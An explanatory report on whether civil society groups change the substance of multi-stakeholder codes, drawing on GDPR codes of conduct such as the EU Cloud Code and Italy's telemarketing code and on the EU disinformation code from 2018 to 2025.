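# Does civil society participation change the substance of multi-stakeholder codes?

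## What a multi-stakeholder code is and how influence on one is measured

A multi-stakeholder code is a set of commitments for an industry that companies draft with civil society organisations, and often with officials or academics. These codes cover subjects such as the handling of personal data, disinformation on online platforms and palm oil farming. Companies can usually choose whether to sign, although a law may give them a reason to.

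Multi-stakeholder codes spread in the 1990s and 2000s. MSI Integrity, a research organisation that began as a project at Harvard Law School, traced their history in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). Journalists and campaigners had exposed sweatshops, deforestation and breaches of privacy, but governments were unable or unwilling to hold multinational companies to account, so civil society groups joined with companies to write voluntary standards. By 2010, almost 40 international initiatives of this kind had started. MSI Integrity counts only initiatives in which more than one stakeholder group sits on the main decision-making body. Many codes called "multi-stakeholder" would not qualify, because non-governmental organisations (NGOs) only comment on a text that others adopt.

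The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023), a handbook for policy staff, distinguishes self-regulation from co-regulation. In self-regulation, an industry writes a code on its own initiative and enforces it itself. In co-regulation, lawmakers set the objectives, deadlines and monitoring methods, and entrust recognised parties, including NGOs, with reaching the objectives. Pure self-regulation is uncommon at EU level because the Commission generally prompts or helps with the drafting.

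### Why governments use codes, and who counts as civil society

The Commission argues that an industry can sometimes reach a policy goal faster and more cheaply through a code than under mandatory rules, and can revise the code as technology changes. According to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, very specific rules for fast-moving technologies go out of date before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance means. Lawmakers can instead put broad duties in the statute and leave the detail to a code. Technical standards could also supply the detail, but standards bodies can take years to write them. Relying on a code means giving up some control. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's code for general-purpose AI leaves providers considerable discretion over how they comply, and the Commission concedes that voluntary agreements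 lack the usual means of enforcement.

The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) ruled out self-regulation and co-regulation, including codes, where "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". Twenty years later, the Commission's toolbox excluded no policy area in advance. Codes now deal with privacy, speech and AI, and their wording matters to many people who are not signatories.

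Civil society groups usually claim to speak for those people. The European Commission's *EU Strategy for Civil Society* (2025), as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) summarises it, covers non-state, not-for-profit, independent, non-partisan and non-violent organisations through which people pursue shared objectives and ideals. Rights, consumer, environmental and AI safety groups fit this description. An industry association may also be non-profit, but it belongs on the industry side because it acts for the companies that a code would bind. Academics are harder to place because some share the aims of NGOs and some work closely with companies. EU lawmakers list academia separately from civil society in the AI Act.

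### What participation might achieve

On one account, participation changes the text. NGOs know things that drafters do not, can point out gaps in clauses, and in some processes can withhold a vote or signature that the others need. According to a version of this view in the Commission's toolbox, voluntary agreements work when the interests of society and industry coincide, but when those interests diverge, companies are unlikely to act without outside influence from the Commission or NGOs.

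The rival account is that industry or government decides the text, and the presence of NGOs makes it acceptable. MSI Integrity observed that governments and consumers often treat membership of an initiative as evidence of good practice, and warned of whitewashing where initiatives offer assurances that outsiders can't check. Official endorsement may add to the effect. A post in *Rethinking MSIs*, a blog series from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights refer directly to multi-stakeholder initiatives, and that 23 countries mention them in national action plans. Survey experiments would be needed to test whether NGO names on a code raise public trust in it, because comparing drafts can't show this.

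MSI Integrity's overall conclusion was that the "grand experiment has failed", as quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* page. It was judging whether initiatives protect people, hold companies to account and provide remedies. This does not settle whether NGOs changed the wording of the codes, because a code with strong clauses can still fail if it isn't enforced.

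Participation might also prevent a worse text. Writing about lobbying in general, Dür (2008) points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a group that fails to move a decision its way may have spent its effort countering another group, and may have "avoided an even worse outcome". To an outsider this looks the same as failure, because the NGOs asked for a great deal and the text got weaker. More than one of these accounts can be true at once, since a group can win one clause while its signature lends credibility to all the others.

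### Ways to take part

How an NGO can change a text depends partly on its role in the process. A drafter who only consults NGOs asks for their views, often before a text exists, and does not have to reply. NGOs that act as advisers are involved more regularly and may publish an opinion, but the drafter can disregard it. NGOs that comment on successive drafts can see which of their points were adopted and argue for the rest again.

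An NGO that signs a code publicly endorses it and may take on commitments of its own, so its refusal to sign can embarrass the other parties. Voting gives a group a share in the decision. Where the rules require consensus, or a majority within each stakeholder group, NGOs can block a text.

Statutes sometimes set out these differences through their choice of verbs. Under the AI Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI) may invite model providers "to participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society organisations "may support the process". The wording in the act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 116*, is weaker still, stating that the office "could, where appropriate, consult with" these organisations.

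However, a group's formal standing is a poor guide to its power. An NGO with a vote may have far fewer votes than companies do, or lack the staff to read every draft. Another post in the series by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic therefore tests how democratic an initiative is by starting with its rules for managing unequal power among board members. Any group can also leave publicly and campaign from outside.

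### Five questions about substance

Successive drafts of a code may differ in hundreds of places, but many of the differences don't matter. For example, a new opening paragraph on the importance of human rights doesn't require anyone to do anything. The substance of a code is what it requires, which readers can identify by asking five questions. The clauses in the table come from an imaginary code on product safety.

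| Question | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| What conduct does the code cover? | Testing of toys only | Testing of all products |
| Who is bound? | Companies that opt in to the chapter | Every signatory and its suppliers |
| How strict is the verb? | Companies "may consider" testing | Companies "will" test |
| Who verifies? | The company itself | An independent auditor, who publishes the results |
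| What follows a breach? | A note in the annual report | Loss of the safety label, or a fine |

"Reasonable efforts" lies between the two verbs. A company that promises reasonable efforts to test its products has to show that it tried, but it can comply fully even if some products go untested.

A clause can become stricter and narrower in the same round of drafting. Drafters may replace "reasonable efforts" with "will" but also limit the clause to toys when it previously covered all products. Someone who counted only the verbs would record a gain for the NGOs, although the duty as a whole may have shrunk.

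### How researchers measure influence

Influence on a code is the difference between the final text and the text that the drafters would have adopted had civil society not taken part. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell 2001) uses a narrower definition, in which influence occurs when NGOs intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. This excludes cases where a drafter foresees an NGO's objection and meets it before anyone raises it. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about environmental groups and climate policy, argue that studies have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. Meetings, comments and budgets are easy to count, but an NGO can have plenty of all three without changing the code.

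The natural first step is to compare drafts, which shows exactly which words changed and between which dates, but not why. A ministry and an NGO may have asked for the same amendment, or the drafters may have corrected their own mistake. The comparison also misses anything settled before the first available draft, which may be a lot. Dür imagines a researcher who sees hardly any lobbying as an EU directive passes and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they had shaped the proposal before the Commission approved it.

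A second method, preference attainment, measures how close the final text came to what a group wanted. It compares only demands and outcomes, so it can detect influence from private meetings that left no record and can be applied to many decisions at once. Statistical studies of lobbying success rely on it for this reason. But a group may get what it wanted because the public or a powerful ally wanted the same thing. Dür also points out that a group that wins on 20% of the issues looks weak in a simple count, even if those are the only issues it cared about.

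It is also hard to find out what a group wants, because its public positions may be bargaining positions. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a study of submissions to the Commission's consultations on AI regulation, suggests that business associations may amplify their concerns in public, even when they have good access to officials. A group that opens with an inflated demand and settles for what it privately hoped for will seem to have lost.

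In process tracing, researchers use documents and interviews to follow a clause from proposal to final text and establish who caused each change. They look for the demand, the meeting or submission where it was made, the drafter's response and the resulting words. Done well, it is the only one of these methods that tests rival explanations step by step. But it is slow, and the evidence usually has gaps. If the decisive conversation was private, a researcher with strict standards of proof may miss real influence.

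Even when the chain is complete, researchers can disagree about how much influence counts as a lot. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and fended it off. The study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had influenced only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieved its aims deserves a higher rating.

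Researchers can also ask the participants, who know about channels of influence that no document records but have reasons to distort their answers. An NGO may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Dür reports that in European trade policy, NGOs complain that they are weak and business is powerful, while business lobbyists complain of the reverse.

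Dür recommends combining methods, arguing that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. But there is no formula for reconciling the methods when they disagree.

### A worked example

Suppose a code's strictness could be scored on a scale where industry wants 0 and NGOs want 100. The first draft scores 60 and the final text scores 40. The NGOs' preference attainment is 40, and the text has moved 20 points away from their position. Their influence depends on where the text would have ended without them, which neither figure measures.

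| Final text without NGOs | Actual final text | Influence of NGOs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | +20 | They prevented a worse text |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | They changed nothing, though they may have lent legitimacy |
| 50 | 40 | −10 | Their presence made the text weaker |

Officials may find it easier to defend a concession to industry when they can say that NGOs took part, which would make the last row less surprising.

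The published drafts are identical in all three cases, so a weakened text proves neither that participation failed nor that it succeeded. Any group that has lost ground can claim that it would otherwise have lost more, but the claim is credible only with evidence that 20 was a real prospect. Such evidence might be an industry demand that the drafters accepted and then dropped after NGOs objected, or a similar code that companies wrote alone.

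Attainment scores also depend on how much a group asks for. With the final text at 40, an NGO that wanted 45 would be 5 points away and one that wanted 100 would be 60 points away, even if the second alone had kept the text from falling lower.

Political scientists use the term "reversion point" for what happens if the parties agree on nothing. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of success also depend on whether researchers take it into account. A code at 40 is 30 points better for the NGOs than no code if existing law stands at 10, but 30 points worse if a law at 70 would otherwise come into force.

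### The legal backstop

A legal backstop is a law, or a credible threat of one, that applies if the code is weak or companies do not sign. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Heritier and Eckert (2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe. They found that the threat of legislation prompts industry to regulate itself, but that control is weak once industry has averted the legislation.

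Car makers faced such a backstop in the 2000s. The Commission had recognised voluntary agreements with European, Japanese and Korean manufacturers to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. In 2007 it reported progress towards the target of 140 grams per kilometre, but concluded that the EU would miss its goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. It then announced plans for a binding law under which better engine technology would cut the fleet average to 130 grams.

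Article 56 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to impose common rules if drafters could not finish the code for general-purpose AI by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate. Companies that do not sign a finished code must still meet the underlying duties. The Commission warns in its guidance on the code for labelling AI-generated content that non-signatories will have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

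A backstop makes NGO influence harder to measure. Companies that expect a law at 70 may accept a code at 60 even if no NGO takes part in the drafting. If legislators lose interest, the same companies may hold out for 30, however well the NGOs argue. Outside campaigns raise a similar problem, because a group can frighten companies into a concession without joining the drafting. Crediting a change to participation therefore requires the dates of bills, court cases and boycotts as well as the dates of the drafts.

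## GDPR codes of conduct: industry drafts and others are consulted

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It sets broad duties for controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and for processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Articles 40 and 41 let an industry write a code that spells out how those duties apply to it. Civil society groups have no guaranteed seat or vote in this procedure and can at most expect the drafters to consult them.

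### How a GDPR code comes about

The drafter must be an association or other body that represents controllers or processors. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, lists trade associations, academic organisations and interest groups as possible drafters in its *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019). But each of them has to show that it represents the companies in the sector, for example by the share of them it has as members, so a consumer group would struggle to qualify on its own.

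The association submits its draft to a data protection authority, which first checks that the file is complete. The authority then assesses whether the code meets a real need, gives specific and testable rules, and contains enough safeguards for data subjects, the people whose data companies use. A draft that merely repeats the GDPR fails. If the authority refuses a code, it gives reasons, and the association can revise and resubmit it. When a code covers several countries, other national authorities help with the review and the EDPB gives an opinion.

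Under Article 41, an accredited monitoring body then checks on the companies that have signed the code and deals with breaches. Signing is voluntary, but the GDPR binds companies whether or not they sign. Signatories can still be fined, although authorities take adherence to the code into account when they set a fine.

The GDPR mentions consultation on codes only in its preamble. Recital 99 states that drafters "should consult relevant stakeholders, including data subjects where feasible", and have regard to the views they receive (gdpr-info.eu, *Recital 99 Consultation of Stakeholders and Data Subjects*). Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not by themselves create duties. The EDPB made this expectation firmer by listing consultation among the conditions a draft must meet before an authority will review it in full. The association must describe whom it consulted and how extensively,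 or explain why consultation was not feasible. It does not have to adopt or reply to any of the comments.

Few industries have used the procedure. In July 2024 the Commission counted two transnational codes and six national ones, according to SCOPE Europe's *Echoes of Synergy* (2024). SCOPE Europe is the monitoring body for two of these eight codes. Both transnational codes are for cloud providers, which store and process other organisations' data.

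### The EU Cloud Code

The larger of these projects, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, took nine years. In 2012 the Commission published a cloud computing strategy, convened industry representatives as the Cloud Select Industry Group and asked them to write a data protection code. Europe's data protection authorities, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, declined to endorse the group's draft, and the industry began rewriting it. By 2018 a general assembly of companies had taken over the text. *Data watchdogs seek 'added value' in GDPR cloud codes*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, Cisco, Google and Workday as members. The Belgian data protection authority approved the code in May 2021, after a favourable opinion from the EDPB.

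Accounts of this history mention no consumer or privacy group among the drafters or commenters. One reason may be that the code governs dealings between organisations. A cloud provider's customer is usually a company or public body, so the provider doesn't deal directly with the people whose data it stores.

The regulators' part is easier to see. According to *New EU Code of Conduct for cloud providers*, by the Dutch consultancy Privacy Company, the authorities insisted in 2015 that the code leave no confusion about whether a provider acts as processor or controller, and objected that it did not interpret the concepts of personal data and anonymisation. Privacy Company adds that in 2018 the authorities still saw no added value in the code. That criticism probably comes from a February 2018 letter that, according to Pinsent Masons, the authorities sent to CISPE, which drafted the rival code.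 In it they also urged CISPE to separate binding requirements from optional ones. The revised EU Cloud Code, published later that year, made its list of controls mandatory for any company declaring adherence. This fits the regulators' advice, but the companies may have planned it anyway.

The regulators seem to have gained little on the largest issue. The approved code covers only personal data that customers entrust to the provider, not metadata such as the logs a provider generates each time someone opens, edits or sends a file. It requires providers to follow their customers' instructions when acting as processors, but has no rule for when a provider becomes a controller, which was the regulators' concern in 2015. Privacy Company called the result "a farce".

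The authorities could approve such a code because the EDPB's guidelines allow it to be as narrow as the sector likes, provided that data subjects can tell what it leaves out. The authorities' power to refuse approval delayed the code for years, but the companies still chose its scope. Privacy Company thought that large buyers had done better. The Dutch government, which buys cloud services centrally, published its own privacy assessments and negotiated with Microsoft. Microsoft then improved its privacy terms worldwide.

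### Who wrote Italy's telemarketing code

At least nominally, a consumer body helped write the Italian code on telephone marketing and sales. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened work on the code on 5 May 2022, according to Deloitte Legal's *Codici di condotta* (2022). By late July eight associations had a complete draft. Seven represented businesses, including call centres, telecoms operators and direct marketers. The eighth was the Osservatorio Imprese e Consumatori (OIC, "observatory of businesses and consumers").

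OIC is not independent of business. Assocontact and OIC's press note *Codice procedurale OIC in materia di telemarketing* (2020) describes it as uniting 11 consumer associations and companies to find solutions that both sides share. Assocontact is a call-centre association and another of the eight promoters. The two already had a joint telemarketing code that required callers to use visible numbers that people could ring back. A similar rule appears in the 2022 draft, so OIC may have influenced the text before anyone outside saw it. However, a 2018 Italian law already required callers to identify their line, and the joint code doesn't show which of the two wanted the rule.

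Other groups could comment during the public consultation, which ran until 9 September 2022. Confindustria's *Code of Conduct for Telemarketing and Teleselling Activities* (2022) invited comments by email to Confindustria, the employers' federation and one of the promoters. The promoters would share the comments with the Garante and could publish them. They received 24 contributions with over 90 proposals. According to Confindustria's *Progetto di Codice di condotta per le attività di telemarketing e teleselling*, they adopted several while trying to preserve the draft's structure and goals. They sent the revised text to the Garante on 10 November. The Garante approved it in March 2023, but the code took effect only after its monitoring body was accredited a year later.

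### What changed between the draft and the final text

The final text, Asseprim and other associations' *Codice di condotta per le attività di telemarketing e teleselling* (2024), keeps nearly all the articles of their consultation draft. The table lists some of the main changes under the five questions about substance. A "client" is a company that commissions sales calls.

| Question | July 2022 draft | March 2024 text | Direction |
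|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct does the code cover? | Excludes surveys and market research | Also excludes customer satisfaction calls | Looser |
| Who is bound? | Signatories and, by contract, their outside suppliers | Also, by contract, clients that have not signed; expressly includes callers based abroad | Stricter |
| How strict are the duties? Staff training | At suitable intervals | At least once a year | Stricter |
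| Proof of online consent | For example, a record of the IP address and time | For example, the same record plus a message to the person, or a confirmation by reply | Stricter |
| Saturday calls | 11:00 to 19:30 | 10:00 to 19:00, with 15 minutes' tolerance at either end | Looser |
| Who verifies? | Clients test call centres, for example with decoy phone numbers | Clients also check a sample of contracts | Stricter |
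| What follows a breach? A contract that began with an improper call | Goes ahead only if the customer, once informed, asks for it | Continues if the customer confirms it, or does not respond to documented attempts at contact | Looser |

More of the rows show the rules becoming stricter, but the rows differ in importance. Annual training is a small burden for a serious company, and the new forms of proof are only examples. The last row affects consumers directly. Under the draft, someone who ignored the company's messages was free of the contract, but under the final text that person may remain a customer.

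Some clauses became broader in one respect and narrower in another. The draft required agencies working for several clients to keep staff from handling more than one client's business at the same time. The final text extends the rule to all suppliers, but it bars staff from working on several contact lists at once only where this breaches their instructions and the code. The duty to report objections also became narrower. The draft required call centres to tell the client about people who refused all telephone marketing or all calls from the client's sector, while the final text mentions only objections to the client itself.

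Other protections stayed the same. Both versions require contracts with call centres to include penalties for sales that began with an improper call, and suggest a penalty of three times the lost commission. Both also draw the monitoring body's members from candidates nominated by the promoting associations and reserve no seat for consumer groups, though the final text calls for more experience and rules out second terms.

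### Who caused the changes

Very few of these changes have a documented author. The comparison covers both the consultation and the Garante's review, so a new clause could have come from either. Confindustria's notice does not identify who proposed which changes. The Garante's decision, in Gazzetta Ufficiale (2024), records comments from its staff on the application to accredit the monitoring body, but none on the clauses of the code. According to the decision, the promoters proposed one change, that the first monitoring body serve three years instead of the five set in the draft.

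Better proof of consent helps consumers, but the Garante could have asked for it, and so could reputable companies that were losing business to less careful rivals.

Under the code, a refusal voiced during a sales call counts as a withdrawal of consent. In *Il Garante Privacy approva il codice di condotta sul telemarketing*, the law firm ADVANT Nctm traces this rule to the Garante's December 2022 order against the energy company Edison, but the rule was already in the July 2022 draft. The Garante may still be its source, because according to the draft's preamble, the code aims to clarify requirements the authority had laid down over the years. If so, the Garante influenced the rule through earlier enforcement, before the consultation began.

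The drafting of a parallel code on telemarketing, overseen by Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, is better documented. AGCOM (2023) records that a group of drafters circulated an agreed text in November 2022. The telecoms company Vianova and the call-centre association AssoCall sent comments on 1 December. AssoCall joined the drafters at its own request, and the March 2023 version included both organisations' comments. OIC took part in the wider discussions but was not a drafter. The changes that can be traced to a particular organisation came from industry.

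### How consumer groups received the code

Consumer groups disagreed about the telemarketing code when the Garante approved it in March 2023. Sky TG24's *Telemarketing, arriva il Codice di condotta* reported that Massimiliano Dona, president of the Unione Nazionale Consumatori, dismissed it as a useless fig leaf. He argued that call centres which respect the law don't need a code, and that this one does little about those which systematically break the law and go unpunished. He also thought earlier codes had achieved nothing. The union wanted automatic compensation for people who receive unlawful calls, and a change in the law to let the competition authority punish calls to anyone on the national opt-out register.

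Codacons, another consumer association, called the code a new starting point. By its figures, more than 2.5 million of the 4 million people on the opt-out register were still getting sales calls. Assoutenti's president, Furio Truzzi, also welcomed the code and rejected the criticism as unjustified, partly because consumer groups had helped to write it. This use of participation to vouch for the text fits the legitimation account. But Truzzi conceded that the code could not solve the problem alone, and asked the government for an opt-in system, in which companies could call only people who had signed up.

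Neither version of the code goes that far, since both let signatories call numbers listed in public directories unless the owner has joined the opt-out register. Measured by preference attainment, the groups therefore did poorly on their largest demands. But they made these demands to the government after the text was settled, and may never have put them to the drafters.

### Whether the regulator replaces NGOs

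In both examples the data protection authorities did much of what an NGO might have tried to do. They represented people who were absent from the drafting, and they could refuse the text. An NGO could in principle make use of that power by telling the authority that the drafters had not consulted the NGO, or by resubmitting a comment they had rejected. This would have been easy in Italy, where the promoters had promised to pass the contributions on to the Garante.

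No group is documented as having used this second route for either code, and the contacts on record are with industry. In June 2023 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2023) said it was working actively with the sector's law-abiding companies to finalise the code, while it fined others and, for the first time, confiscated databases of potential customers. Inside Privacy's *Italian Garante Approves Code of Conduct on Telemarketing and Telesales* reports that the regulator had noted the broad consensus behind the code within the industry when it announced its approval. On this evidence, approval by a regulator mostly replaces NGO influence.

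An authority is an imperfect replacement for an NGO because the two look for different things. The authority checks whether a code applies the GDPR properly and protects data subjects well enough. An opt-in rule for phone numbers in public directories would go beyond Italian law, so the Garante had little basis for insisting on one. A consumer group with a veto could have held out for it.

The record is thin, but some of the 90 proposals may have come from consumer groups and succeeded. Drafters give the evidence of their consultation to the authority, and under the EDPB's guidelines, the authority publishes the approved code, not the comments. An association can therefore satisfy the consultation requirement without outsiders being able to check what difference the consultation made.

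NGOs may also have had little reason to try harder. A GDPR code cannot lower the legal standard, so a group that ignores a weak code loses less than it would if the code replaced a law. Working on 90 proposals would also leave less time for complaints, lawsuits and lobbying. The Unione Nazionale Consumatori took its case to Italy's Parliament, arguing in a November 2024 submission that energy contracts are too complex for companies to sell by telephone at all (Camera dei deputati, 2024).

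## The EU disinformation code: from advisory board to signatories

The EU's code on disinformation gave civil society a more formal role than the GDPR does. Platforms and advertisers wrote the first version in 2018 while an outside board advised them. In 2022, NGOs and fact-checkers signed a second version alongside the companies. The code commits online platforms, search engines and the advertising industry to act against false or misleading content that may harm the public, much of it legal. Since July 2025 it has been part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) framework, the EU's law on online platforms.

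### One group wrote and the other advised

The idea for the code came from an expert group that the European Commission had convened. Chase (2019) recounts in *The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* that the group published its report on 12 March 2018, five days before news broke of Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data in elections. The experts complimented the platforms on the steps they had already taken. In April the Commission published a much harsher policy paper, which accused the platforms of falling short and announced a forum to draft a code.

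The Commission divided this forum into a working group of platforms, advertisers and their trade associations, which wrote the code, and a Sounding Board of representatives of the media, civil society, fact-checkers and academia. The Sounding Board could comment on drafts and give a final opinion but had no vote on the text.

Unlike a typical group of NGOs, the board was made up largely of media representatives. The European Federation of Journalists (EFJ) lists 12 people who signed the board's opinion. Seven represented publishers, broadcasters or journalists, three were academics, and the other two came from the consumer organisation BEUC and the International Fact-Checking Network. Newspapers and broadcasters compete with platforms for advertising, so some members had commercial as well as public reasons to want strict rules.

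### What the working group changed

The working group delivered its first draft on 17 July 2018. In a statement included in the European Commission's *A draft code of practice on online disinformation* (2018), the advisory board asked for concrete commitments, clarity about who commits to what, measurable indicators and redress for breaches. Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner in charge, said she relied on the board to improve the text.

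Two more drafts followed, at the end of August and on 13 September. The forum discussed the second on 17 September, and the minutes are in the European Commission's *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018). The Commission listed three improvements since July. The clause on political advertising now mentioned disclosing the sponsor and the amount spent. The companies also acknowledged that fact-checkers could help identify sites that spread disinformation, and promised to cooperate with a planned network of fact-checkers. The minutes do not attribute these changes to anyone. But Siada El Ramly of the platforms' trade association, who spoke for the working group, said that the August draft reflected the board's comments and advice from outside lawyers.

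The board's spokesperson, the academic Ravi Vatrapu, said it could not support the code in its present form. The representatives of commercial television, public broadcasters, radio stations and journalists left the meeting. Those who stayed discussed nine further changes that the board wanted. The table compares these changes with the published *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

| Request on 17 September | Published code | Adopted? |
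|---|---|---|
| Disclose the criteria for targeting political adverts | Disclosure "could include" the sponsor and amount spent; targeting criteria are absent | No |
| Cut advertising on all sites that spread disinformation | The commitment gives only misrepresenting oneself as an example | No |
| Say more about how algorithms work | The purposes mention "general information on algorithms"; no commitment follows | No |
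| Report the staff and money spent on the problem | Absent | No |
| Have a reviewer check that companies signed every relevant commitment | The reviewer accounts for the commitments "signed on to" | Partly |
| Promise more support for research | Companies will share data or otherwise work with researchers "if relevant and possible" | Partly |
| Make expulsion a last resort | After trying all reasonable avenues, signatories may invite a company to withdraw | Yes |
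| Protect anonymous accounts | Nearly the same words | Yes |
| Recognise freedom of expression | Companies should not remove lawful content solely because someone thinks it false | Yes |

Some of the matching wording may already have been in the September draft. Even so, the requests that succeeded limited what anyone could demand of the companies, while those that failed would have cost the companies money or exposed their business to scrutiny.

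At the same meeting, the Commission had also suggested changes on targeting criteria, advert placement and algorithms. The companies turned down requests that both the board and the Commission supported.

### The opinion of 24 September

The Sounding Board (2018) unanimously adopted its final opinion on 24 September. It found that the code had no common approach, no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives, and no tool for compliance or enforcement. The board concluded that this was not self-regulation as EU lawmakers define it, and referred throughout to the "so-called Code of Practice".

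The companies published the code two days later, with no sign that they had changed it in response to the opinion. According to the Sounding Board's *Joint Press Statement* (2018), the board formally transmitted its opinion on 26 September, the day the code was published. The forum had planned to hand over the code and the opinion together, so the board was assessing a finished text. The news agency Agence Europe, in *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation adopted by multiparty forum despite divisions*, described the final version as very similar to the previous version, from July.

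All four complaints also apply to the published text. Companies could choose which commitments to sign, and the code allowed "different approaches" to fulfilling them. Many commitments were to "encourage" something or use "reasonable efforts". The section on performance indicators set no targets and listed topics that an annual self-report "may include". A company could withdraw from any commitment at any time, and the worst penalty for a breach was an invitation to leave the code.

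The working group saw the process differently. Its launch statement, reproduced in AIM's *Statement of the Working Group on the Code of Practice*, described "considerable pressure to deliver within a very challenging timeline" and thanked the board for its feedback. It presented the code as the non-regulatory first step that the expert group had recommended. El Ramly had also told the September meeting that the group had responded to the board's comments, including those it did not adopt, which is more than the GDPR requires of code drafters. The code's preamble addresses the complaint about a common approach by stating that the signatories operate differently and have different technologies and audiences.

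Not all NGOs outside the forum wanted a stricter code. Global Partners Digital's *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2018) judged the vast majority of the commitments proportionate and warned against further measures encouraging platforms to remove or demote content. It agreed with the board that self-reporting was weak, but its other main demand was a right of appeal for people whose posts a platform had demoted. ARTICLE 19's *EU: New Code of Practice on Disinformation fails to provide clear commitments* blamed the process, objecting to the splitting of the forum in two and to a system in which companies followed the "implicit wishes of public authorities" to avoid harsher regulation. A code that satisfied the broadcasters might therefore have alarmed the free-speech groups.

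### How the Commission reopened the code

The board had asked the Commission to test the code around the May 2019 European elections and publish an assessment early that year. It repeated the request in December, in the EBU's *Sounding Board on Disinformation looks to action plan to address short-comings* (2018). According to the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022), officials did monitor Facebook, Google and Twitter between January and May 2019, focusing on the elections.

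The Commission was already planning to follow up, so this apparent success may not be due to the board. On the day the board adopted its opinion, Agence Europe's *Code of good practices on disinformation expected for 26 September* (2018) quoted a Commission source who called the July draft insufficient. The source said the Commission would check by the end of December whether further action was needed.

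A fuller assessment in September 2020 found important gaps in the code, and in May 2021 the Commission issued guidance on how the signatories should close them. That July, existing and prospective signatories opened the drafting to other organisations. The strengthened code had 34 signatories when it was signed on 16 June 2022. By early 2025 the signatories included fact-checkers such as Maldita and Pagella Politica, and NGOs such as Avaaz and Reporters Without Borders. Reporters Without Borders also joined the drafting of the EU's AI code but later left.

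NGOs had a chance to influence the guidance before the drafting began. In a March 2021 submission, EU DisinfoLab (2021), a Brussels-based NGO, asked for measurable indicators, data by language or country, and a permanent monitoring body that would include NGOs and that the Commission could chair. The 2022 code contains a version of each. But on indicators, EU DisinfoLab was agreeing with a Commission discussion paper, which had already proposed the two kinds used in the final code, one for each platform's actions and another for the code's overall effect on disinformation.

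### The four complaints in the 2022 code

The new code was far longer, with 43 commitments and 128 specific measures. The table draws on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*, which contains an overview and the full text, and on the NGO Democracy Reporting International's descriptions of individual commitments.

| Complaint in 2018 | Response in 2022 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No common approach | Companies still choose their commitments but must explain what they leave out. Commitment 14 calls for a shared understanding of manipulative practices. | Partly |
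| No meaningful commitments | Specific duties on advertising, data for researchers and fact-checking, the last in Commitments 30 to 32 | Largely, on paper |
| No measurable objectives | Standard indicators, some for each member state, which large platforms report every six months. The code sets few targets for the results. | Partly |
| No compliance or enforcement tool | A permanent task-force, which the Commission chairs, and a public website for the reports. The code has no penalties of its own. | Barely, until the DSA applied |

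The later code also took up several requests that the working group had turned down in September 2018. Under Commitment 38, signatories must devote enough money and staff to the code. Measure 18.1 requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. Both go further than the 2018 requests for reporting on resources and clearer language on algorithms.

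Fact-checkers gained the most from the 2022 code. The 2018 code described them as a possible source of information and included a promise to support their network. Under the 2022 code, platforms that sign the relevant chapter must extend fact-checking to every member state and language, use the results more consistently, and work towards fair payment. Fact-checkers took part in drafting the 2022 code and had a direct interest in these clauses, so this chapter is where they most likely had influence. However, no published record shows who proposed which clause, and the Commission also wanted a stronger code.

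### Platforms withdraw commitments

X, formerly Twitter, left the code in 2023 under Elon Musk's ownership, as Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* notes. The other large platforms stayed but reduced their commitments in January 2025, when the signatories applied to have the code recognised under the DSA.

The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including disinformation. Following a recognised code counts as evidence that they are doing so. In return, they must undergo independent annual audits of whether they keep their commitments under the code. The Commission and the national regulators endorsed the code in February 2025, and the audit requirement applies from 1 July 2025.

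Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the documents in which platforms list their commitments. On average, the number of measures each service had signed fell by 31% between 2022 and 2025. Fact-checking measures fell by 64%, those on political advertising by 55% and those on research by 52%. Participation in the task-force fell by only 5%.

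| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Fact-checking measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | Dropped all |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | Dropped all |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | Dropped all |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | Dropped all |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | Kept some, on condition that similar services do the same |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | Kept most, but under review |

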